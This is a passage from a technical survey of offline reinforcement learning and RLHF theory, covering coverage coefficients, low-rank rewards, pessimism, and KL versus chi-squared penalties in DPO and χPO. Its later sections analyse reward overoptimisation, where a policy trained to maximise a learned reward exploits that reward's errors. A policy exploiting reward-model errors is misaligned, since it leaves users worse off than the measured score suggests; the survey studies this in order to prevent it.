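Some large problems are easier. Chen and Jiang consider an agent that sees images of a small grid world. The number of possible images may be enormous, but each comes from one of a few hidden positions. For such problems, there is always a data distribution with C equal to the number of hidden positions times the number of actions. With 50 positions and 4 actions, C is 200, however many images there are. The recorded data must still include visits to every position.

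### Evaluating a fixed policy from human preferences

These coefficients are simplest to use when evaluating a policy fixed in advance, because the target distribution then does not depend on r̂. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a guarantee for this task when the reward must be learned from people's choices. For each of H steps, the data consist of K recorded transitions from the behaviour policy and K_HF human choices, whose options come from a separate distribution.

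To fix the constant that comparisons leave open, Li and colleagues add a third option to every choice, always the same one, whose reward is zero by definition. Their algorithm fits a neural network to the choices by maximum likelihood and subtracts the network's prediction for the reference option. It then works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits a second network to the learned reward plus the predicted value of what follows. Apart from logarithmic factors, the expected error in the policy's total reward is at most of order

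H × κ₁ × (K^(−α/(2α+d)) + √(D/K)) + H × (κ₁ + κ₂) × K_HF^(−α̃/(2α̃+2d̃))

The factor κ₁ measures the shift between the target policy and the recorded transitions, and κ₂ measures the shift between the target policy and the preference data. Each is the sum of √C_avg over the steps, with the maximum taken over a class of smooth functions and neural networks. Without any shift, both equal H. The bound adds the two factors, so a poor match in the preference data does not multiply the effect of a poor match in the transitions.

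The exponents depend on dimension. D is the number of raw input coordinates, such as the pixels of an image. If the inputs lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension, d is the dimension of that surface. The number of features through which the reward depends on the input is d̃, and α and α̃ describe how smooth the functions are. With α̃ = 2 and d̃ = 2, the reward term shrinks as K_HF^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. With d̃ = 20, halving it takes about 4 million times as many. Increasing D loosens the bound far less, because D enters mainly through √(D/K).

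Li and colleagues think this explains why a small set of human judgements can be enough to fine-tune a large model. The theorem supports that explanation if the reward is smooth and depends on few features, as they assume. They also assume that the transitions turn candidate value functions into smooth ones, but not that the network can represent r* exactly. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the exponential growth of the bound with the reward range.

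Li and colleagues also argue that their measure of shift can be much smaller than the largest density ratio, because two distributions may differ sharply in small regions and still give smooth functions similar averages. The comparison with C_max is correct, since C_avg never exceeds C₂. But under their definition, smoothness does not reduce the coefficient below C₂. Their class contains every sufficiently smooth function below a certain size, and multiplying a function by a constant does not change its ratio. The maximum therefore runs over smooth functions of every size, which can approximate w arbitrarily closely, so the coefficient equals C₂ for any finite degree of smoothness. The tolerance of 0.001 produced the same fragility in the two-action example. Low intrinsic dimension improves the rate of learning in their theorem but does not reduce the penalty for the shift.

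### Which coefficients can be estimated

Chen, Chen and colleagues objected that an earlier coefficient for preference data cannot be computed because it contains the true reward. C_max and C₂ don't have this problem because they depend only on the two distributions. If there is one step, the situations stay the same and both policies are known, w can be computed as the target policy's probability of an action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of the same action.

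An analyst can then estimate C₂ by drawing actions from the target policy in the recorded situations and averaging w. Averaging w² over the recorded actions estimates the same quantity but is much less reliable. In the two-action example, a dataset of 500 records has a 61 per cent chance of containing no action 1. Averaging w² then gives 0.81, although the true value is 10.8 and C₂ can never be below 1.

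C_max is harder to estimate because the largest ratio may occur in a situation that nobody recorded. A sample therefore gives only a lower limit, but knowing how the data were generated can give an upper one. For example, if the behaviour policy gave every action a probability of at least 0.05, C_max is at most 20 for every target policy that faces the same situations.

When w is known, the analyst can also estimate the error on the target directly, without r*. If y is the recorded score, then

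E_data[w × (y − r̂)] = E_target[r* − r̂]

For scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of this estimate is at most √(C₂/M), so C₂ limits how noisy the check can be for a given M. With C₂ = 10.8 and M = 10,000, the bound is 0.033.

With several steps, or with an unrecorded behaviour policy, w is unknown. Xie and Jiang let the learner supply a class of candidate weights and choose the function whose weighted average error is small for all of them. If combinations of the candidates can reproduce the true weights, a coefficient of the C₂ type multiplies only the sampling noise. In their squared-error method, C₂ also multiplies the error from using too small a function class. *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the corresponding assumption density ratio realizability. It cannot be confirmed from the data in regions the data do not cover.

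The class-relative coefficients do contain r*, but realizability offers a way round this. Since r* is somewhere in R, the analyst can compare every pair of candidates:

C_pair(R) = max over r, r′ in R of E_target[(r − r′)²] / E_data[(r − r′)²]

This number is at least C_sq(R), and estimating it requires samples of situations and actions from both distributions but no scores. A class of 121 functions has 7,260 pairs, and a computer can check them all. For linear rewards, finding the maximum is an eigenvalue problem. For a neural network, a search may miss the worst pair, so it gives only a lower bound on the coefficient, while a guarantee needs an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues note that their analysis also works with the recorded situations and actions in place of the data distribution, which removes one unknown. But if two networks agree on every record and differ on the target, the coefficient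 is infinite.

An unknown target is a more serious obstacle. The single-policy coefficient for the best policy depends on which policy is best, and therefore on r*. Other agents' future policies do not appear in the records. In such cases the analyst can use the uniform coefficient, which does not depend on a particular target. For a one-step problem in which the distribution of situations does not change, this coefficient is one divided by the smallest probability that the behaviour policy gives to any action, or 1,000 in the two-action example.

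## Linear and low-rank rewards: coverage by direction

In the two-action example, records of action 0 give no information about action 1, so one rare action makes the coefficients large. If rewards depend on a few features that many actions share, records of one action help predict the rewards of others. The data then have to cover directions in feature space, and the learner can sometimes accurately predict the reward of an action it has never seen.

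### The error at a single point

Suppose again that r*(s,a) = θ* · φ(s,a), where φ lists d known features, and that r̂ has the same form with weights θ̂. Write Δ = θ̂ − θ* for the error in the weights and Σ = E_data[φφᵀ] for the data covariance. When the data are numerical scores, the training error is

ε = E_data[(Δ · φ)²] = ΔᵀΣΔ

so a bound on Δ in the norm weighted by the data, like the one given earlier for comparisons, is a bound on √ε. To get from there to a single situation and action, multiply Δ by Σ^½ and φ by the inverse of Σ^½. Their product stays the same, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

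|r̂(s,a) − r*(s,a)| = |(Σ^½Δ) · (Σ^−½φ)| ≤ √ε × √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)

The last factor is the length of φ(s,a) in the norm defined by the inverse data covariance. It is small if many records have feature vectors near the direction of φ(s,a) and large if few do. The squared length averages d over the data, so a point with a squared length near d is about as well covered as a typical record.

Suppose there are two drugs, A and B. The features are (1,0) for a patient who gets A alone, (0,1) for B alone, (1,1) for both and (0,0) for neither. The reward is the patient's improvement in health. Drug A adds θ_A to the reward and drug B adds θ_B.

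Suppose half the recorded patients got A alone and half got B alone. Then Σ has ½ in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, and the squared length of (1,1) is 2 + 2 = 4. Nobody got both drugs, so the density ratio for that treatment is infinite, but the squared error of its predicted reward is still at most 4ε. If ε = 0.02, the prediction is off by at most about 0.28.

Now suppose half the patients got both drugs and half got neither. The records depend only on the sum θ_A + θ_B. Weights that are 0.3 too high for A and 0.3 too low for B fit every record as well as the true ones. The learner therefore cannot predict the effect of A alone, and the corresponding vector, (1,0), has infinite squared length.

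A few informative records do not help much. If 1 per cent of patients got A alone, 1 per cent got B alone, and the rest were split evenly between those who got both and those who got neither, the squared length of (1,0) is 50.5. With ε = 0.02, the limit on the squared error is about 1, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

These guarantees require realizability, meaning the true reward must belong to the assumed model class. If the two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together, a linear model can fit the first dataset perfectly but be badly wrong about the combination, and no test on those records would reveal the mistake.

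Adding λI to Σ, as in the earlier parameter bound, makes the matrix invertible but adds no information about uncovered directions. In such a direction the length becomes ‖φ‖/√λ, while the parameter bound contains the term λB². The product is at least B‖φ‖, which is a limit on the size of the reward that holds without any data.

### Coverage from comparisons

When people compare answers, Σ is built from feature differences, and the bound applies to differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). The first feature cancels in every comparison, so its weight stays unknown and (1,1) has infinite length. The difference between the two actions, (0,1), has length 1. They therefore subtract a reference vector from all features before measuring coverage, and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. The subtraction does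 not change which action is best.

Comparisons can also cover pairs that nobody compared. Suppose each answer has its own feature, half the comparisons set answer a against b, and half set b against c. The error for a against c is the sum of the errors for the two recorded pairs, so its square is at most 4 × ε_pair. Zhu and colleagues state the general condition: if we link every two actions that someone compared, the links must connect all the actions. Longer chains allow larger errors. With ten equally common links, the squared error between the two ends can be 100 times ε_pair.

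### The relative condition number

A target distribution usually contains many situations and actions. The relative condition number compares how much the target and the data contain of each direction x, and takes the worst case:

C_rel = max over x of (xᵀ Σ_target x) / (xᵀ Σ_data x)

Setting x = Δ gives E_target[(r̂ − r*)²] ≤ C_rel × ε. For linear rewards with unrestricted weights, C_rel is the class-relative coefficient C_sq(R) and equals C_pair(R), so an analyst can estimate it without knowing r*.

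Like C_sq(R) in general, the relative condition number never exceeds the largest density ratio. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, note that the two quantities are equal if each combination of situation and action has its own feature. Shared features make C_rel smaller. For a policy that always prescribes both drugs, the first dataset has C_max = ∞ and C_rel = 4. For a policy that always prescribes A alone, the dataset in which 1 per cent of patients received A alone has C_max = 100 and C_rel = 50.5.

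Like other class-relative ratios, C_rel can overstate the danger. If no patient in the data received one drug without the other, C_rel is infinite even when the target policy prescribes A alone to only one patient in a million.

*Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (2023) compares several related measures. One is the squared length averaged over the target, E_target[φᵀΣ⁻¹φ]. Another, which results from one choice of an exponent in the paper, is the squared length of the target's average feature vector. This second measure equals C_avg(R) and limits the error in a policy's average reward. It can be finite when C_rel is not. For example, suppose the data contain only patients who took both drugs or neither, and the target policy gives A alone to half the patients and B alone to the other half. The average feature vector is then (½,½), and the learner can predict the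 policy's average reward well without knowing what either drug does by itself.

The average squared length lies between C_rel and d × C_rel. If the target is the same as the data, C_rel is 1 and the average squared length is d. Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*, call the average squared length an equivalent definition of C_rel, but this is true only up to a factor of d.

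### Unknown features and low-rank decision processes

If the learner must also learn the features, r̂ may use features φ̂ that differ from the true φ*. The error is then θ̂ · φ̂ − θ* · φ*, which is linear in the concatenated features (φ̂, φ*), so good coverage of φ* alone is no longer enough. In the drug example, a second candidate for φ could agree with the first on A alone and B alone but give the combination different features. The first dataset could not distinguish the two candidates, so the guarantee for the combination would no longer hold.

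In problems with several steps, the way situations follow one another can make up for part of this loss. A low-rank decision process is one in which the probability of moving to situation s′ has the form

P(s′ | s,a) = φ*(s,a) · μ*(s′)

where φ* and μ* are unknown lists of d numbers. One way to picture it is that each situation and action randomly selects one of d hidden causes, and the hidden cause determines the distribution of the next situation. *Offline Multitask Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this generalises linear decision processes, in which the learner knows φ* from the start.

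Let g(s′,a′) be any error at the next step. Given s and a, its expected value under the target policy is φ*(s,a) · v for some fixed vector v, whatever the shape of g. The unknown process has turned an arbitrary error into a linear function of the true features one step earlier. The bound for linear functions then carries the error from the data to the target. The next action a′ still has to be reweighted from the behaviour policy to the target policy, which costs a factor

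ω = max over s and a of π_target(a|s) / π_behaviour(a|s)

Uehara, Zhang and Sun apply this argument to errors in a learned transition model. Because it works for any function, it also works for the error of a reward model:

average error at the next step ≤ √(C_rel × ω × ε)

Here C_rel compares the true features at the current step, and ε is the training error at the next step. The usual density ratio multiplies a mismatch in situations by a mismatch in actions. With low-rank structure, C_rel replaces the mismatch in situations, but the mismatch in actions remains.

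This helps if there are many possible situations and few actions. With four actions that the behaviour policy chooses equally often, ω is at most 4. It doesn't help with a single-step problem, where the mismatch is entirely in the actions. In the two-action example, ω is 1,000 for a policy that always plays action 1, the same as C_max. It also doesn't help with a chatbot whose whole answer counts as one action, where the number of possible actions is enormous.

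Both papers prove offline guarantees under partial coverage, their name for single-policy coverage. Uehara and Sun's algorithm finds a policy whose total reward falls short of any covered policy's by at most

c × √( C_rel × ω × rank(Σ) × log(|class|/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ × M) )

where the class contains the candidate transition models and rank(Σ) is at most d. If the data stay in a few directions, this rank can be well below d, and the guarantee still holds for policies that stay in those directions too. Earlier results for such problems needed known features or data that covered every policy.

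The algorithm has to consider every transition model that fits the data about equally well, which is rarely feasible. Uehara and colleagues replace this search with one maximum-likelihood fit and a penalty on poorly covered actions. Their bound replaces ω × rank(Σ) with d⁴ω², where ω is now the largest value of 1/π_behaviour(a|s), which is at least the number of actions. For d = 10 and four equally likely actions, the factor rises from 40 to 160,000, so their bound requires about 4,000 times as much data, ignoring constants and the scale of the rewards.

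Both papers treat the reward as known and say that extending their results to an unknown reward is straightforward. This is true for numerical scores, but with human comparisons the learner would also face the problems caused by a wide reward range and missing constants.

### Rewards that are low-rank across users

People often want different things, and a developer may want a separate reward for each of them. The rewards then form a table with one row for each user and one column for each situation and action. The table has low rank if a few shared factors explain everyone's tastes. In the simplest case, with a single factor, every row is a multiple of every other:

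| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1** | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **User 2** | 0.2 | ? |

User 1 values Y twice as much as X, so user 2 must value Y at 0.4, even though user 2 never rated Y. The prediction fails if no user rated Y. It also fails if both users give X a reward of zero, because their ratings of X then give no information about how their tastes are related.

A reward table for 1,000 users and 1,000 situation-action pairs has a million entries, but if its rank is 5, only 9,975 numbers are free to vary. *Multi-User Reinforcement Learning with Low Rank Rewards* (Nagaraj, Kowshik and colleagues, 2023) proves that for a fixed rank, the number of samples needed for all users together grows roughly with the sum of the table's two dimensions instead of their product. In the paper's setting, users share the same transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards.

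This result applies to online learning. The algorithm first explores the environment without regard to rewards. It then picks users at random and designs policies that visit the entries it still lacks, because standard methods for completing a table assume that the known entries are spread at random. With a fixed dataset, the learner cannot choose which entries it sees. Recommendation logs, for example, mostly contain items that the system predicted a user would like, so entire regions of the table may be empty.

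The same idea applies to human feedback. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) combines low-rank structure with contextual information, and *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) considers both personal rewards and ways to merge people's preferences. A simple contextual model sets the reward to xᵀΘφ(s,a), where x describes the user and Θ is a matrix of unknown weights. With 20 user features and 100 answer features, Θ has 2,000 entries, but if its rank is 3, it has only 351 free parameters.

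If a developer fit this model to a fixed set of comparisons, an offline guarantee would require coverage of combinations of users and answers. For example, if doctors judged only medical answers and lawyers only legal ones, the data would cover both professions and both subjects well but contain little information about what doctors want from legal answers.

### Three kinds of rank and the number of agents

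"Low rank" therefore refers to different assumptions in different papers:

| What has low rank | What is small | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A reward or transition model | The number of features, d | Uehara and Sun |
| A table of users and items | The number of shared taste factors | Nagaraj and colleagues |
| The interaction between agents | The number of agents in each term of the reward | Zhan and colleagues |

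Adding users to a low-rank table differs from adding agents to a game because users do not affect one another's rewards. In a game, φ may depend on the actions of all N agents, and the bounds can still grow exponentially with N even when φ has few features.

The running example shows this for binary actions. A reward that can be any function of the joint action needs 2ᴺ features, one for each combination. The feature vector of the target, in which all agents play 1, has squared length Cᴺ, the same as the density ratio. With N = 10 and C = 2, the number of features and the coefficient are both 1,024.

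Reducing the number of features to two may not reduce the squared length. Suppose the reward is a constant plus a bonus when all agents play 1. The bonus is absent from every other combination, so the learner must estimate it from the one record in 1,024 in which everybody plays 1, and the squared length is again exactly Cᴺ = 1,024. Having few features therefore helps only if the data also cover them well. If the reward is instead a constant plus a separate contribution from each agent, there are 11 features and the squared length is 1 + N(C − 1) = 11. This additive reward is a simple case of low interaction rank.

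Ni, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games*, run into the same difficulty with transitions. Their low-rank games have P(s′|s,a) = φ*(s,a) · μ*(s′), where a is now the joint action. As an example they take a game in which each observation comes from one of Z hidden states, and write it with Z × A features, where A is the number of joint actions. With two actions per agent, A = 2ᴺ. The rank of the transition table is in fact at most Z, because the probabilities of the Z next hidden states can serve as features. But this does not remove the exponential growth. Up to logarithmic factors, their general algorithm needs

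H⁶ × d⁴ × A² / (accuracy)²

episodes to find an approximate equilibrium, where accuracy is the equilibrium gap that it may leave. Going from 2 to 10 agents with binary actions multiplies A² by about 65,000, even if d stays the same.

Ni and colleagues avoid this growth by restricting which agents affect one another. In their factored games, each agent has a local state that depends directly on its own action and on the previous states of at most L agents. The number of episodes then grows only as N⁴, but it is exponential in L, and the exponent of d is 2(L + 1)², which is 18 for L = 2. They cite a lower bound for single-agent problems showing that some exponential dependence on L is unavoidable in the worst case. Their experiments had only two players with three actions each, so they do not test how the method scales.

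These results are also online, since the algorithm collects new episodes by self-play, and they concern low-rank transitions rather than rewards. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies the offline case, in games with linear rewards and fixed preference data. It measures coverage by the average length of the joint-action features in the norm defined by the inverse data covariance. That length can grow exponentially with N even when the reward has only two features, as in the example with a bonus for playing 1 together.

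## When the policy is chosen by maximising the learned reward

The policy that maximises r̂ goes wherever r̂ is highest, and r̂ can be high either because the true reward is high or because the model overestimates it. The target distribution therefore depends on the reward model's errors and tends to concentrate where the model overestimates reward the most.

### How maximisation finds the errors

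The running example now has one common action and twenty rare ones. Every recorded score is 0 or 1. The common action has a true reward of 0.5 and 1,000 records, while each rare action has a true reward of 0.4 and two records. The learner predicts each action's reward by averaging that action's recorded scores.

A rare action gets two scores of 1 with probability 0.4² = 0.16, and its predicted reward is then 1. The chance that this happens to at least one of the twenty rare actions is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or 97 per cent. The maximising policy therefore almost always chooses a rare action whose reward r̂ overestimates by 0.6 instead of the better common action. The expected training error is about 0.005, because the rare actions make up 4 per cent of the data, but the squared error on the target is 0.36.

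If a policy fixed in advance plays one of the twenty rare actions at random, predictions that are too high largely cancel those that are too low, and the expected error in its estimated reward is zero. Maximising the learned reward selects actions whose predictions are too high, a bias that economists call the winner's curse. The bias is strongest for actions with few records. With 200 records for each rare action, the chance that any of them has a predicted reward above 0.5 falls to about 3 per cent.

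The transfer inequalities still hold, because they apply to every r̂ and every target distribution, including one that depends on r̂. However, the coefficient now depends on the chosen policy, which is unknown until the reward has been fitted. In the example, the chosen action makes up 2 of 1,040 records, so its density ratio is 520.

The earlier check, which compares weighted scores with predictions, also fails if it reuses the training records. The chosen action's two scores and its prediction are all 1, so the estimated error is zero. The check needs records that played no part in choosing the policy.

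### Two sources of regret

Write J(π) for the expected true reward of a policy and Ĵ(π) for its expected learned reward. Let π̂ be the chosen policy and π a comparator, usually the best policy. The regret, which is the true reward lost by playing π̂ instead of π, splits into three parts:

J(π) − J(π̂) = [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which r̂ underestimates the comparator plus the amount by which it overestimates the chosen policy. In the example, when the comparator is the common action and r̂ is exact on it, the three brackets are 0, −0.5 and 0.6, so the regret is 0.1.

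Applying the chi-squared transfer to both errors gives

regret ≤ √(C₂(π) × ε) + √(C₂(π̂) × ε)

where C₂(π) is the mean squared density ratio of π. A dataset that covers good behaviour well makes C₂(π) small. But C₂(π̂) can be as large as the data permit for any policy, so a guarantee made in advance needs uniform coverage.

### Pessimism

Pessimism removes the error at the chosen policy. The learner keeps every reward function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it:

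J_low(π) = min over plausible r of E_π[r]

It then chooses the policy with the highest J_low. If r* is among the plausible functions, J_low(π̂) is at most J(π̂), so the chosen policy can't be overestimated. Putting J_low in place of Ĵ in the decomposition leaves only the error at the comparator:

regret ≤ J(π) − J_low(π) ≤ √(C₂(π) × ε′)

Here ε′ bounds the training error of every plausible function, and is usually a constant factor larger than the bound for r̂ alone. The guarantee now requires only single-policy coverage and holds for all comparators at once, so the chosen policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well.

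In the example with twenty rare actions, Hoeffding's inequality gives lower limits that hold for all 21 actions with 95 per cent probability. The limit for the common action is its average minus 0.055, or about 0.445. For an action with two records, the margin is 1.23, so the lower limit is zero even if both scores are 1. The learner therefore plays the common action.

A pessimistic learner can need far less data than a plain maximiser. In the two-action example with C = 1,000, a plain maximiser is certain to choose action 0 only if ε is below about 0.00001. For the class of 121 functions, the general formula then requires about 8.6 million samples. A pessimistic learner needs an ε′ of about 0.01, which takes roughly a thousandth as many samples, ignoring the constant factor.

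Pessimism also rejects good actions that the data barely cover. If one of the twenty rare actions had a true value of 0.9, it would need about 15 records before its lower limit exceeded that of the common action. This is consistent with the theorem, because a comparator with poor coverage has a large C₂(π).

For linear rewards the lowest plausible value has a simple formula. If the plausible weights are those within a distance b of θ̂ in the norm weighted by the data, then

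J_low(π) = θ̂ · x − b × √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

where x is the policy's average feature vector, measured from a reference vector when the data are comparisons. The penalty is thus proportional to the length that measures coverage for linear rewards.

Zhu and colleagues prove that learning can succeed with this correction and fail without it. Under their coverage assumption, the regret of the pessimistic method falls in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ))/M). On some problems that satisfy the same assumption, the policy that maximises the plain maximum-likelihood reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every M above 1.

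This failure can occur with only two actions. Suppose action 0 is better than action 1 by 1.25 units. Each of the M records compares the two actions with probability 1/M, and otherwise compares action 0 with itself. The chance of exactly one informative comparison is at least 0.37, and action 1 wins it with probability 0.22. If it does, maximum likelihood sets the reward of action 1 as far above that of action 0 as the class allows, so the policy that maximises the learned reward chooses action 1. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.37 × 0.22 × 1.25 ≈ 0.10 for every M. More data do not help because the probability that a record compares the two actions falls as M grows. If that probability stayed fixed, maximum likelihood would eventually rank the actions correctly.

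A pessimistic learner measures rewards relative to action 0, so action 0 has a relative reward of exactly zero. Action 1 could still be worse after a single win, so its lowest plausible relative reward is negative, and the learner keeps action 0.

### When a low error is enough without pessimism

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* studies when a low test error alone ensures low regret. The error is the mean absolute error divided by the range of r*, and regret is scaled so that the best policy has 0 and the worst has 1. A data distribution is safe for an error level η and a regret level L if, for every r̂ with an error of at most η, every policy that is optimal under r̂ has a regret below L.

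Their positive result is that if the data give every situation and action a positive probability, some η above zero makes the distribution safe. It is enough that

η < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of J / range of r*) × p_min × L

where γ is the discount factor and p_min is the smallest probability that the data give to any situation and action. The paper also shows that this threshold is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. In the two-action example with C = 1,000, the exact threshold is 0.001, the probability of action 1. Reversing the ranking takes an error as large as the whole gap between the rewards, but if the error lies on action 1, only one record in 1,000 counts it.

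This result has little practical use for a chatbot. If there are a million possible combinations of prompt and answer, p_min is at most one in a million, and the result requires an error at least that small.

If η stays fixed, an error below η does not guarantee low regret. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least L, and the data give a total probability below η to all the situations and actions it visits. Some reward model with an error below η then makes this policy optimal, as in the earlier example of harmful answers with cat emojis. Collecting different data may not help. If there are at least 1/η such high-regret policies, and no two of them visit the same situations and actions, every data distribution gives too little probability to what at least one of them visits, so no distribution is safe. For η = 0.01, a hundred different styles of harmful answer would be enough.

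Lukas and his co-authors also show that, without regularisation, a distribution is safe exactly when it satisfies a certain list of linear inequalities. The safe distributions therefore form a convex set with flat sides. Computing the list requires knowing r* and which policies are bad, so the condition is usable only for toy problems.

Regularisation subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, weighted by λ. This changes both kinds of result:

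- If the data cover everything and the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward minus the penalty, a small enough error ensures that training improves on the reference policy.
- If the data give a worst-case policy a probability of at most η/(1 + c), the distribution is still unsafe. The constant c depends on the problem, the penalty, λ and L.

Regularisation lowers the probability threshold at which the data become dangerous, but does not remove the danger. The negative result is limited in two ways. It places no cap on r̂, so an error on a rare action can be large enough to outweigh any fixed penalty. It also fixes the penalty before varying the data, whereas under pessimism the penalty depends on the data.

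Another theorem covers RLHF, where the reference policy usually generates the answers that people compare. If every prompt has at least one bad answer to which the reference policy gives a positive but small enough probability, the data are unsafe even with the usual penalty. Lukas expects language models to meet this condition because they give a little probability to each of an enormous number of answers. Like the other negative results, the theorem shows that a harmful r̂ exists, but not how likely training is to produce it. The example with twenty rare actions shows that ordinary noise can be enough to produce one.

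### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the regularisation in InstructGPT's training can supply pessimism. Whether it does depends on the penalty. The usual one is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, compare it with a chi-squared penalty, assuming that the reference policy generated the data. With w as the density ratio between a policy π and the reference policy, the two penalties are β times

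KL(π) = E_π[log w]  and  C₂(π) = E_π[w]

Since C₂ is the chi-squared divergence plus one, penalising either amounts to the same thing. The logarithm makes KL much less sensitive to rare actions. Take a policy that plays action 1 a tenth of the time:

| Probability of action 1 in the data | KL | C₂ | Limit on the average error for ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 10.8 | 0.033 |
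| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 10,001 | 1.0 |

When action 1 becomes a thousand times rarer, the KL penalty roughly triples, but the possible error grows thirtyfold, to the full range of the reward.

The chi-squared penalty grows fast enough to pay for the error. If π̂ maximises Ĵ(π) − βC₂(π), the decomposition gives

regret ≤ √(C₂(π) × ε) + βC₂(π) + [√(C₂(π̂) × ε) − βC₂(π̂)]

For any π̂, the bracket is at most ε/(4β), because the square root grows more slowly than the penalty. Setting β to ½√(ε/C₂(π)) gives

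regret ≤ 2√(C₂(π) × ε)

which depends only on how well the data cover the comparator. With a KL penalty, the bracket becomes √(C₂(π̂) × ε) − β × KL(π̂), which can be large because C₂ can be enormous while KL is small.

If rewards have a range of R, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can have density ratios up to about exp(R/β), while the penalty that Huang and colleagues use limits them to roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these bounds are about 22,026 and 11.

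Their algorithm, χPO, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log w as the reward of an answer, and χPO uses β(w + log w) instead. The added w supplies the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm keeps every probability positive, which the derivation requires. Up to a constant, the regret of χPO is at most

V × e^{2R} × √(C₂(π) × log(|Π|/δ)/M) + βC₂(π) + V² × e^{4R} × log(|Π|/δ)/(βM)

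where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and V limits the differences between the rewards that these policies imply. The corresponding bound for DPO is of order

√((C₂(π) + max C₂) × ε_pair)

where the maximum runs over all candidate policies. Huang and colleagues argue that this is tight for methods without pessimism.

Both guarantees assume a form of realizability, namely that the policy class contains the optimal regularised policy. The factor e^{2R} makes χPO's bound grow exponentially with the reward range. The best β also depends on C₂(π), and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose that β from the data. Setting β proportional to 1/√M, without using C₂(π), gives a weaker bound, with C₂(π) in place of its square root.

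Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four answers. A safe answer is worth 0.5 and makes up half the data. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2M), and one is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner does not know which. The fourth answer is worth 0 and makes up the rest. There is about a 13 per cent chance that neither rare answer appears in any of the M comparisons, and the learner may then choose the rare answer worth 0.

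Suppose this happens with M = 10,000 and β = 0.01. The KL-regularised policy gives almost all its probability to the worthless rare answer, and its regret against the safe answer is about 0.5. The χPO policy gives that answer a probability of 0.24 per cent, and its regret is about 0.001. Under the KL-regularised policy, the probabilities of all the recorded answers also fall, including the safe one. Researchers have observed that DPO training can likewise make both preferred and rejected answers less likely.

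A larger β would make the KL penalty work in this example, with regret of only about 0.01 at β = 0.11. But a penalty that strong also limits improvements that the data support, and Huang and colleagues extend the example so that every β makes the penalty either too weak or too strong.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out that DPO can also favour answers the reference policy never gives, because its loss involves only recorded answers. RLHF with a KL penalty on the policy's own answers cannot do this, since the penalty would be infinite. The paper proves that both DPO and IPO, a related method with a squared loss, need uniform coverage. A KL penalty thus rules out answers that are absent from the data but protects only weakly against rare ones.

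### Overoptimisation in language models

Researchers call it overoptimisation when further training against a learned reward makes a model worse. Huang and colleagues tested for it by training a language model with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often the summaries beat a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
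| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The main pattern fits the theory. Reducing β tenfold makes DPO perform much worse but χPO only slightly worse, and at the same β the χPO policy stays closer to the reference policy.

The comparison mainly shows that χPO is less sensitive to a poor choice of β. It doesn't show that χPO produces better summaries when both methods are well tuned, because their best results, 56.5 and 55.8 per cent, differ by less than the experiment's error. The same β also means a stronger penalty in χPO, which adds the chi-squared term to the KL term.

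The theory also doesn't explain part of the table. With β = 0.05, χPO falls to 48.0 per cent after four passes, below its result with a weaker penalty. The theorem concerns the policy that best fits the objective, and its bound has no term for the number of passes. C₂ and ε are not reported for the experiment, so its results can't be used to test the size of the bound.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, connect the collapse of DPO with the shape of its loss. They study methods that fit a policy directly to comparisons, and measure how far the result is from a benchmark policy, which for DPO is the KL-regularised optimum. Their argument has three steps. They divide the excess loss by the loss's curvature c, a measure of how sharply it rises away from its minimum, to limit the squared error on the data. A coverage coefficient C for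 the benchmark policy carries this limit to the answers that the benchmark gives. For small errors, the KL divergence from the benchmark is then of order

√(C × excess loss / c)

The squared loss has constant curvature, while the curvature of DPO's logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the log-ratios between answers grow. This shrinkage happens for the same reason that a wide reward range makes comparisons uninformative.

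This bound requires coverage of only one policy and uses no pessimism. It is consistent with the results on DPO above because the benchmark can itself favour a rare answer by a factor of exp(R/β), so C may be very large.

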